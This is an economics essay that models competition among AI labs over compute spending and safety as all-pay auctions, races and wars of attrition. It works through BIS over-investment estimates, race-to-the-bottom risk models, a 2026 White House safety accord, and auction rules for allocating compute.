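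### Bidding up the price of chips

A bigger budget buys more compute only if someone can supply it. Suppose chipmakers can produce three million suitable chips a year, and three labs spend $30 billion each on them. The chips cost $30,000 apiece and each lab gets a million. If every lab raises its budget by half, the price rises to $45,000 and each lab still gets a million chips. If chipmakers can increase output by 20%, the same increase in budgets raises the price by 25%.

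Scarcity leaves the model's forecast in dollars unchanged, because the lab with the largest budget still gets the most chips, but it reduces how much of the spending is wasted. When supply is fixed, the extra $45 billion goes to chipmakers and their shareholders and uses up no more silicon or electricity. The labs have over-invested from their joint point of view, but society has lost much less than the labs have overspent.

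Compute is in short supply. BIS reports bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute from July to September, and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. A 10% discount on that compute would have nearly eliminated the loss.

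A shortage also gives labs a reason to order early, since rivals can't use the chips a lab has reserved. BIS warns that temporary shortages may add to over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure capacity and then have to pay even if demand is lower than expected.

### Rivals who can see each other's budgets

Unlike bidders in the simple auction, large companies publish their spending plans and revise them during the year. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, learned from Anthropic's share filing that the company plans to set up its own data centres, and its rivals could read the same page. Fitzgerald collects the forecasts that the four largest spenders gave for 2026:

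| Company | Forecast in January ($bn) | Forecast in October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |

These budgets are much more similar than the all-pay equilibrium with identical bidders predicts. The largest, Amazon's, is only about 1.6 times the smallest, Meta's. If four identical companies drew their budgets at random, as the symmetric equilibrium requires, the ratio would be that small only about 0.3% of the time, whatever the prize was worth. One likely reason for the similarity is that companies can see and match each other's plans. Another is that all four need computers for their ordinary cloud or advertising businesses, whoever wins the race.

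All the forecasts rose between January and October. This could be escalation, with each company responding to the others, but the forecasts would also have risen if all four companies saw demand growing faster than they had expected.

Making budgets visible can raise or lower total spending. In an earlier example, two labs value winning at $100 billion and $60 billion, and together they spend $48 billion on average when neither can see the other's budget. If the stronger lab can publicly commit $60 billion first, its rival stays out. Total spending rises to $60 billion, and the stronger lab's profit stays at $40 billion. If the weaker lab has to commit first, it spends nothing because it knows its rival will beat any budget it can afford. The stronger lab then wins for almost nothing.

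Repeated races also give labs a chance to hold back. Suppose two equal labs compete every year for a new $90 billion prize, and both agree to spend a token amount and leave the result to luck. Each can expect $45 billion a year. A lab that breaks the agreement wins $90 billion once, and then expects nothing in later years because the old race resumes. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, keeping the agreement pays when

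45/(1 − δ) ≥ 90,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. For three labs it must be at least two thirds. Any normal company values next year's money more highly than that, so the theory allows restraint, and yet the forecasts show none. The labs may expect one lead to become permanent. In a race that somebody will win for good, the threat of more competition next year loses its force.

### The BIS estimate

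All this makes the all-pay forecast hard to test against actual spending. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and eventually recover 60% of it, their net bids come to $292 billion. If they recover 30%, the figure is $511 billion. Nobody knows the value of the prize precisely enough to say which total is closer to it.

In *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) asks instead how far investment exceeds an efficient level. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, and the winners take most of the revenue. Firms can fund their investment with debt and with stakes in one another. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, so a third of their investment is excessive. If customers respond less to lower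 prices, firms invest around three times the efficient amount.

An example shows why the elasticity of demand matters. Suppose three equal labs share $300 billion of revenue in proportion to their capacity, and one of them adds enough to raise the industry's capacity by 1%. If demand is very elastic, industry revenue might rise by 0.8%, or $2.4 billion, and the lab that expanded would earn $2.8 billion more. If industry revenue rises by only 0.2%, or $0.6 billion, because demand is less elastic, that lab still earns $2.2 billion more, but most of the gain comes from its rivals. Each lab then has nearly as much reason to expand as when demand is very elastic, although the industry as a whole has much less.

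An estimate of 1.5 is modest compared with the simplest all-pay auction, in which the labs would jointly prefer to spend almost nothing. The BIS model compares investment with the technology's returns, and by that standard a good deal of investment is worthwhile.

Early commitment makes a bust more likely in the model. A lab that waits learns more about demand but may lose the market to a rival. Suppose a $50 billion data centre will bring in either $100 billion or $20 billion, with equal odds. Building it now earns $10 billion on average. Waiting to find out which would earn $25 billion on average, because the lab would build only in the good case. But if a rival builds first and takes the market, the lab that waited earns nothing. The lab therefore builds now, with a 50% chance of losing $30 billion.

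Amodei described much the same problem in December 2025: Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which growth should beat about nine times in ten. This approach is reassuring if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic has little history to base them on.

Debt matters most after a disappointment, when firms may sell AI hardware to repay their lenders. Because the hardware is specialised, these sales drive down its price, and the resulting losses grow with the amount of debt. One firm's failure can then spread through the chain of loans and stakes. Debt may also encourage firms to invest aggressively in the first place. *The AI investment race* cites *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986), which showed that shareholders of an indebted firm can gain from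 taking bigger risks, since they keep the profits if things go well while lenders share the losses if they don't.

The BIS annual report applies the same kind of model to the sector's surplus, which it defines as revenue minus capital spending and debt service. The surplus shrinks as competition drives up investment, and it could turn negative if AI proves half as productive as hoped and some of the financing is withdrawn. The report also cites the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms, each of which began with a real breakthrough and ended in a recession. These cases show how such a boom can end, but not how often that happens, because the list includes only booms that went bust.

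The BIS is more careful than *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which presents the boom as headed for a reckoning. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the boom can last if the technology turns out to be productive enough.

### Can demand justify the spending?

The companies say they are building for customers they already have or expect to have. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. If customers are already waiting for capacity, a new data centre is unlikely to go unused.

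But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that anyone will need the capacity that arrives in 2035. Part of today's demand also comes from the race. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon to train a better model than Google's, Amazon treats this as customer demand and invests to meet it. If the labs all slowed down, some of the demand that justifies the data centres would disappear.

Efficiency gains add to the uncertainty. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it says will make the service profitable once revenue grows. If other services improve as quickly, the same chips could do ten times as much work, and customers would have to use AI ten times as much to keep them in use. They might well, since cheaper computing has often led people to use much more of it.

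Investors appear less sure about the spending than the companies are. Quiroz-Gutierrez links fears about it to a fall of about $1 trillion in the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them in technology.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) argues that investment can run far ahead of revenue without anyone being irrational, because investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning the best one whatever its rivals do. This claim is stronger than the all-pay auction supports, since a lab in the auction does best to spend nothing if it expects a rival to bid the full value of the prize. The claim fits the similar budgets of the four large companies better than random bidding does. It also implies that heavy spending by all four does not prove they expect enough demand for all of them.

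*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much growth would justify the spending. It finds between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional economic growth by 2030, with AI making up 8% to 39% of the economy. The range is so wide that a fairly ordinary technology might justify the spending, or it might take an extraordinary one. The method also assumes that investors are acting sensibly, so it can't show that they are. If firms invest partly to take business from one another, the growth they expect could be lower than these estimates.

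A better argument against the BIS estimate is that the surplus in the BIS annual report counts only what customers pay. Including the rest of their gains would raise the estimate of the efficient level of investment. Studies of particular tasks often find that AI saves workers 20% to 50% of their time, though estimates for whole economies are much more modest.

Suppose that, for the three labs with a combined $300 billion of revenue, the extra 1% of capacity costs $2 billion and raises industry revenue by only 0.2%, as in the less elastic case. The lab that builds it earns $2.2 billion more in revenue, for a profit of $0.2 billion. Its rivals lose $1.6 billion, so the three labs together are $1.4 billion worse off. But the extra capacity also lowers prices, which saves customers about $2.4 billion. If a faster race harms no one else, society gains about $1 billion from an investment that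 the labs would jointly have preferred to avoid.

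## What happens to safety when labs compete on speed?

In the basic all-pay auction, a bid costs only the lab that makes it. AI may differ because a lab that sacrifices safety for speed could cause a disaster that also harms its rivals and everyone else. Several models of AI races include this shared risk. In most of them, labs choose how fast to go or how much safety to give up, rather than how much to spend.

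### Giving up safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race between AI developers who decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Gan cites it for the finding that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers in the model choose only once, so they can't watch one another and respond.

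A simple example of this trade-off uses the scoring rule from the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety, but leaves out luck so that the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The example assumes that each team values only its own success and that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one.

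If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. When one team raises its level by 0.01, its AI is 0.01 more likely to work if the team wins, which it does 1/n of the time. But its chance of winning also falls by 0.01, and a win is worth s. The gain of 0.01/n equals the loss of 0.01s when s = 1/n, so two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

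If each of n teams knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c/n. If all capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up and still win. In both cases the winner's safety level averages 1/(n + 1).

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if teams know their own capability, or everyone's |
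|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely because each team is less likely to win, and its own safety matters to it only if it wins. Information also raises the risk here, although Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities can lower it when luck plays a large role.

This race model works like an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays, rather than an all-pay auction. A team that cuts safety and loses never deploys its AI, so it gives up nothing by cutting it. A team's score is its bid, its capability is what winning is worth to it, and its safety level is what it has left after paying. Safety can therefore collapse even when teams waste no money on losing bids.

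### One budget for speed and safety

Labs pay for speed whether or not they win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed.

A much simpler model produces the same effect. Suppose a firm's chance of being first is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the probability that the winner's AGI is safe is the share of its budget spent on safety. If each firm again values only its own success, then with n firms, each does best to spend n/(2n − 1) of its budget on safety. This share falls from two thirds with two firms to five ninths with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 44%.

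Only shares matter in that example, so doubling every budget would change nothing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. The effect on safety changes direction at a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size, while in larger markets they race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

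In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion and has a 30% chance of happening, whoever wins. The winner expects to lose $20 billion and each loser expects to lose $90 billion, so the prize they compete for is the $70 billion difference.

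The same account suggests that extra resources are most likely to help when there are few competitors, because each firm can then work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than always taxing or restricting resources. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

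Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical size. Limiting each lab's compute would delay AGI in either case, but it might lower the risk in a crowded market and raise it in a concentrated one. A regulator who misjudged the market could therefore delay AGI and still make it more dangerous.

### When one lab's bid costs its rivals money

The basic all-pay auction can include a shared risk. Suppose three identical labs compete for a $90 billion prize by spending on compute and capabilities. Each dollar any lab spends adds ten cents to every lab's expected losses from a disaster.

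Each dollar a lab spends now costs it $1.10, so the labs together spend $90 billion divided by 1.1, or about $82 billion on average. The danger reduces their spending by only 9% because each lab ignores the 20 cents of expected losses that its dollar imposes on the other two. With those losses included, each dollar costs the three labs $1.30 in total, so they pay about $106 billion on average for a prize worth $90 billion.

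Each lab loses $5.5 billion on average, which can't happen in the basic auction, where a lab can guarantee a result of zero by spending nothing. In this version, a lab that spends nothing still bears a third of the extra risk its rivals create. A lab that publicly withdrew would lose even more, $8.2 billion, because the two remaining labs would still spend $82 billion between them on average. The average total doesn't depend on the number of equal bidders.

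In the original auction, the labs as a group can expect, at worst, to spend as much as the prize is worth. When bids endanger rivals, the group can expect to lose more than that, even though each lab bids rationally and none would gain by dropping out.

The example assumes that every dollar adds the same amount of danger. Compute used for safety research might reduce the danger, and the last step towards a very capable model might be far more dangerous than earlier steps. A model of the timing of development can allow for both possibilities.

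### How much faster would three labs go?

Gan builds such a model for what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, puts another 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level, which is dangerous in itself.

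The lab that arrives first isn't certain to win the commercial prize. If lab i arrives in month T_i, its chance of winning is

p_i = e^(−kT_i) / (e^(−kT_1) + … + e^(−kT_N)).

This is the logit rule from an earlier section, with arrival dates in place of spending. Gan sets k, the contest's sensitivity to timing, at 0.075 per month. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals then wins 55% of the time, so a large lead helps but doesn't guarantee a win.

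A racing lab that arrives a month sooner is more likely to win and gets its money earlier. Suppose each lab has a business worth $100 billion if no catastrophe happens, and the winner gets another $300 billion. A lab with a one-in-three chance of winning then expects $200 billion in all. Arriving a month sooner raises its chance from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth $5 billion, a gain of 2.5%. Getting the money a month sooner adds another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

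Against this, the lab has to set the extra danger. But the other two labs bear two thirds of the danger that it adds, so it counts only a third. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the danger avoided, counting all three labs, is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this the racing hurdle and writes it as

Nr + k(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here $300 billion out of $600 billion. The hurdle has three parts. Impatience accounts for r, or 0.25%. Ignoring the danger to rivals adds (N − 1)r, or 0.5%. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5%.

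These percentages measure cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. Starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay that removes 8.3% lowers the chance to about 73%. If the three labs chose one common pace for their joint benefit, they would accept a month that removed as little as 0.25%. The prize would no longer be a reason to hurry, since one of them would win it at any pace.

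| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common pace | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One common pace, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

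Most of the fall from 75% to 6% depends on labs being willing to wait more than four extra years. If they will wait at most one extra year, even perfect coordination leaves a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe.

The number of labs matters much more here than in the all-pay auction, where adding a fourth equal lab leaves average total spending unchanged. Gan assumes that, at a given pace, adding a lab doesn't in itself make the industry more dangerous. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may respond to a new rival by slowing down, though total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates.

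### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan tries to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of labs ignoring the danger to their rivals. If speed no longer affected who won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 percentage points. A common pace would lower it by 69 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of that reduction.

The answer changes if each lab first counts all the danger its own research creates. Its hurdle then falls from 8.3% to 2.75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Ending the contest after that removes only the remaining 27 percentage points, or 39% of the gap.

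Both calculations are correct. The two causes multiply, so it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including its better odds of winning. Gan reports an average of 65%, but for policy it is more useful to know that removing either cause would greatly slow the race.

These figures depend on how Gan chose k, the contest's sensitivity to timing. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then looked for the k that would make them do so. At that speed, a month of delay removes 8.3% of hazard, while impatience and the danger to rivals can explain a hurdle of only 0.75%. The rest has to come from the contest because nothing else in the model can explain it. The calculation therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed if labs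 did race that fast, not that labs race mainly for the prize.

The 18 months and the 75% are also assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common pace then lowers the chance to 3.8%, and the contest explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of k fits the assumed speed, because labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't refer to a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous.

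Labs in the model also earn nothing from serving customers, so four racing labs would put 95% of their compute into research and leave no capacity for customers. Real labs need that revenue and probably wouldn't go that far, so I would trust the direction of these results more than the numbers.

### If one lab slows down

In Gan's model, if one of three labs adopts the common pace alone, its rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The restrained lab could then gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise about pace wouldn't last.

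The University of Chicago account is more hopeful about such promises. If a company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab slows down a lot, so the two models disagree less about the direction of the response than about how much one lab can achieve. But when a lab slows down only slightly, Gan finds that rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with each lab's existing business.

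Both models also help explain why the head of a lab might call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every lab would restrain a lab's rivals, which it can't do by holding back alone. Such calls may still be insincere, because a lab that is ahead could also want rules that keep the others behind.

Gan finds that publishing research could replace a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the lab would have to consider all the danger its work added. Labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without having to agree on one.

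Publication would work less well in practice. A lab that released its findings after six months would keep a six-month lead, and one that held back its best ideas would still have a reason to race. Foreign competitors could also use whatever labs published. Labs that expected to share everything might have less reason to do research, which is an advantage in this model only because research is so dangerous.

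### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results.

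Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its own pace. The prize still rewards speed as much as before, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3%. Other accounts of the accord support this reading of its terms. Mascellino lists no limit on development speed and notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The text leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but a law that only copied the four layers still wouldn't limit pace.

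The accord could make labs safer without slowing them down. Suppose audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% of compute to 25%. In Gan's model, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, because a safer model makes speed less risky. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs put the same effort into safety but set a common pace, the chance would be 4%.

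A drop of 21 percentage points would still be a very large benefit from a voluntary agreement. It's unclear whether the accord could produce it, because its terms don't require any safety spending. An auditor might find that a company's controls work well even though the company spends very little on safety research.

The audits might also slow labs down in a way that Gan's model leaves out. Under the accord, companies should fix the problems that their auditors find. If a lab had to stop training until it fixed a serious fault, the accord would in effect limit its speed. That would depend on auditors finding such faults and boards being willing to fall behind rivals to fix them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, so each company would still decide whether to stop.

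*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a signatory who has called for slower development, described the accord as only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who also signed, said much the same, according to Duball. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could one day produce a common pace, but competitors who agree to slow down together may face obstacles under competition law.

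### When each lab can see the other stop

Gan's labs each choose one pace and keep to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can start again. The danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using it, and depends only on how far the leader has got. A firm that stops still earns profits from the technology it already has, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

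Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that is level with its rival compares how fast its profits would grow if it continued alone with the rate at which disaster strikes. As the technology advances, the disaster rate eventually exceeds the profit growth rate. From that point on, a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped for good.

This sets an upper limit on the race. When the firms reach it, either can stop without a promise from the other, because it knows the other will see it stop and have no reason to continue. The race also has a lower limit, which is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a firm without a serious rival, so the technology always gets at least that far.

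In one example, Fudenberg and Koh measure technology in years of development. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 30% a year as its own technology improves, and a one-year lead gives it 73% of the market. The danger starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
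| Lower limit when the firms compete | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit when the firms compete | 3.5 | 78% |

At the upper limit, a firm that continued alone would increase its profits at a rate of 80% a year. Of this, 30 points come from better technology and 50 from customers it takes from its rival. Only the 30 points from technology are a gain for the two firms together, which is why they would both prefer to stop after one year.

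The firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times before it. In this example, even a firm known to be the first to stop goes all the way to the upper limit, because stopping earlier would leave its rival ahead. Being able to see each other therefore keeps the firms from racing forever but doesn't make the race safe, since they may still run a 78% risk when they would have preferred 22%.

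### Waiting for the other to quit

When labs watch for signs that their rivals have stopped, the race becomes something like the war of attrition mentioned at the start. Everyone pays, as in the all-pay auction, but the labs can see who is still competing and decide from moment to moment whether to continue.

Suppose two labs each spend $1 billion a week on compute and capabilities, and the one that lasts longer wins $90 billion. Another week is worth its cost only if the rival has at least about a 1-in-90 chance of quitting during it. In equilibrium, each lab therefore quits with that probability every week. The race lasts 45 weeks on average, so each lab spends an average of $45 billion, for a total of $90 billion, the same as in the all-pay auction. But about 14% of the time the race lasts more than 90 weeks, and each lab spends more than the prize is worth.

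A similar contest appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms don't immediately see that a rival has stopped. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and it remains in danger until the rival notices and stops too.

Disaster can still strike after a lab quits, before its rival notices that it has quit. This makes quitting less attractive than in an ordinary war of attrition, where a contender that quits at least stops paying. If the danger is 80% a year and the rival takes six months on average to notice, there is a 29% chance that disaster strikes first. If the rival takes a month on average, the chance is about 6%.

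When detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because the rival would notice a stop too late for it to do any good. Racing forever makes disaster certain, and it can happen even when both firms would have stopped if they had been able to see each other. When detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but on average they pass the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

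Distrust can have the same effect as slow detection. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. They assume the danger is already so high that each firm would stop at once if the other did too. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

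Better monitoring doesn't always help at the middle level. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting to find out. Both firms may then wait for the other to stop first, even though each would have stopped without waiting if the news took longer to arrive. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make a race between wary rivals worse.

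The White House accord gives these firms little of the information they need. Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. To be useful, a published audit would have to show that a lab had stopped or slowed its capability research, but under the accord, auditors check only whether the lab's safety controls work. Real labs can also resume the race after a pause, within days if they have kept their chips and researchers, so a lab that saw a rival pause would have to judge whether the pause would last.

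## Does making losers pay draw out higher bids?

A company or government with a large block of scarce compute could sell access under the all-pay rule, collecting from every lab that bids instead of only the winner. In the standard case, this brings in no more money on average, because labs bid less when they have to pay even if they lose.

### Why the total stays the same

Suppose two labs want the compute. Access is worth between zero and $12 billion to each lab, with every amount equally likely. Each lab knows only its own value, and bids are payments to the seller.

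If only the winner pays, each lab does best to bid half of what access is worth to it. A lab that values access at $6 billion bids $3 billion and wins half the time, so it pays $1.5 billion on average. If losers pay too, the same lab bids $1.5 billion under the earlier formula for secret values. It still wins half the time, because its rival also bids less, but it pays its bid whether it wins or loses, so its average payment is still $1.5 billion.

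Labs with other values also pay the same on average under both rules. If values run from zero to one, a lab with value v pays v²/2 on average, and the two labs together pay

2 × ∫ v²/2 dv = 1/3,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. With values up to $12 billion, that comes to $4 billion under either rule.

Economists call this result revenue equivalence. William Vickrey proved special cases in 1961, and *Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 1999) gives the general conditions. The number of bidders must be fixed, and all of them must be risk-neutral. Each bidder's private information must be drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The item must always go to the bidder with the most favourable information, and a bidder with the least favourable information possible must expect no profit. All auction rules that meet these conditions, including the all-pay rule, raise the same expected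 revenue.

Both rules give the compute to the same lab. The information rent described earlier depends only on how often a lab with each value wins, so the labs make the same profit under either rule and the seller earns the same income.

A seller who wants more therefore has to change who gets the compute, for example by setting a minimum bid. In the example, the best minimum is $6 billion if only the winner pays. If every lab pays, the formula in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) gives an equivalent minimum of $3 billion, because a lab that values access at $6 billion wins only half the time. Either minimum raises the expected total to $5 billion, but a quarter of the time neither lab bids and the compute goes unsold.

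### Paying in safety work

The seller could ask for safety work instead of money. If a dollar's worth of safety work costs a lab a dollar and brings it no other benefit, the labs' safety bids follow the same formulas. The expected total is again $4 billion under both rules, but the labs share the work differently.

If only the winner pays, it does all $4 billion of the safety work. If both labs pay, the winner does $3 billion on average and the loser $1 billion. With values from zero to one, the winner's and loser's amounts are 1/3 and 0 under the first rule, and 1/4 and 1/12 under the second. The second pair follows because each lab bids half the square of its value, and the squares of the higher and lower values average 1/2 and 1/6. Charging losers therefore spreads the work across both labs, but the winner does a quarter less.

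Which pattern is better depends on whether the losing lab can still do harm. Suppose a lab that has done no safety work has a 16% chance of causing a disaster with its next model, and each $1 billion of safety work halves that chance. If the loser can't release a model without the extra compute, only the winner's safety work affects the risk. At the average bids, the chance of disaster is then 1% when only the winner pays and 2% when both do. If the loser releases a model anyway, using chips it already has, the chance is about 17% when only the winner pays and about 10% when both do. Frontier labs that lose one block of compute usually have plenty of other chips, so this example favours charging losers.

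The advantage shrinks as more labs compete. With values still spread evenly up to $12 billion, the average amounts of safety work are:

| Labs | Winner, if only the winner pays ($bn) | Winner, if all pay ($bn) | All losers together, if all pay ($bn) | Lowest bidder, if all pay ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 | under 0.001 |

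Chawla and colleagues prove that the top bid always averages at least half the total of all bids. They treat the losers' work as waste, because someone running a design contest uses only the best design. A regulator, by contrast, values the losers' safety work. With five labs, the losers together do $3.2 billion of it, but the lowest bidder does only about $40 million. Making losers pay therefore achieves very little if the lowest bidder's model is the dangerous one.

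The two rules also differ in when labs do the work. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, liken an ordinary auction to a contest in which contestants only promise what they will do if they win. A lab that wins compute this way may do less than it promised, and the seller must then take the compute back or go to court. Under the all-pay rule, labs do the work before anyone receives access, so the seller has no promise to enforce.

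### When charging losers changes the total

Revenue equivalence fails if any one of several conditions is not met. The table compares the expected totals for two labs, with values of up to $12 billion in every row but the last.

| Situation | Only the winner pays ($bn) | Both pay ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The labs' values are mildly related | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Neither lab can pay more than $3bn | 2.8 | 3.5 |
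| Each lab gains 20 cents from every dollar either lab pays | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Both labs know that their values are $100bn and $60bn | 60 | 48 |

The second row uses an example from Krishna and Morgan (1997), *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, in which one lab's value tends to be high when the other's is. A lab with the lowest possible value expects its rival's value to average $6 billion, and a lab with the highest expects $6.7 billion.

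A lab with a high value therefore expects strong competition. If only the winner pays, a cautious bid is cheap because it will probably lose and cost nothing. If losers also pay, a cautious bid costs the same whether or not it wins, so caution is less attractive and bids rise. Krishna and Morgan call this the losing bid effect. They find that, with related values, the all-pay rule brings in at least as much as an auction in which only the winner pays its own bid, but can bring in less than one in which only the winner pays and the price is the second-highest bid.

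Their result holds only if the labs' values are not too strongly related. Suppose both labs' values lie below $6 billion or both lie above it. A lab whose value is slightly above $6 billion then knows that its rival almost certainly values the compute more, so it bids almost nothing. A lab whose value is slightly below $6 billion expects to win and bids a lot. Chi and colleagues show that, when values are strongly related, the compute can go to a lab that values it less. In their model, charging losers still brings in more with two bidders, but it may bring in less with many. This limit could well apply to AI labs, since they all forecast AI's profitability from much the same evidence.

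Limited budgets also favour charging losers. Che and Gale (1996) explain that bidders with limited budgets reach their limits less often under the all-pay rule than when only the winner pays. In the table's example, a lab bids the full $3 billion two thirds of the time if only the winner pays, and half the time if both do. Che and Gale (1998), in *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, find that even when losers pay nothing, a seller facing bidders with spending limits collects more by charging the winner its own bid than by charging it the second-highest.

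The fourth row covers payments that benefit every bidder, as donations to a shared cause do. Published safety research might have this effect, because each lab can use what its rivals discover. Goeree and Turner (2004), in *How (Not) to Raise Money*, point out that when only the winner pays, a bidder who outbids a rival cancels the rival's payment and loses the benefit of it, so each bidder has a reason to let the other win. If losing labs also pay, the rival's work gets done either way. When each lab gains a share α of every dollar anyone pays, the all-pay total is the usual total divided by 1 − α. With α at 0.2, a $4 billion total becomes $5 billion.

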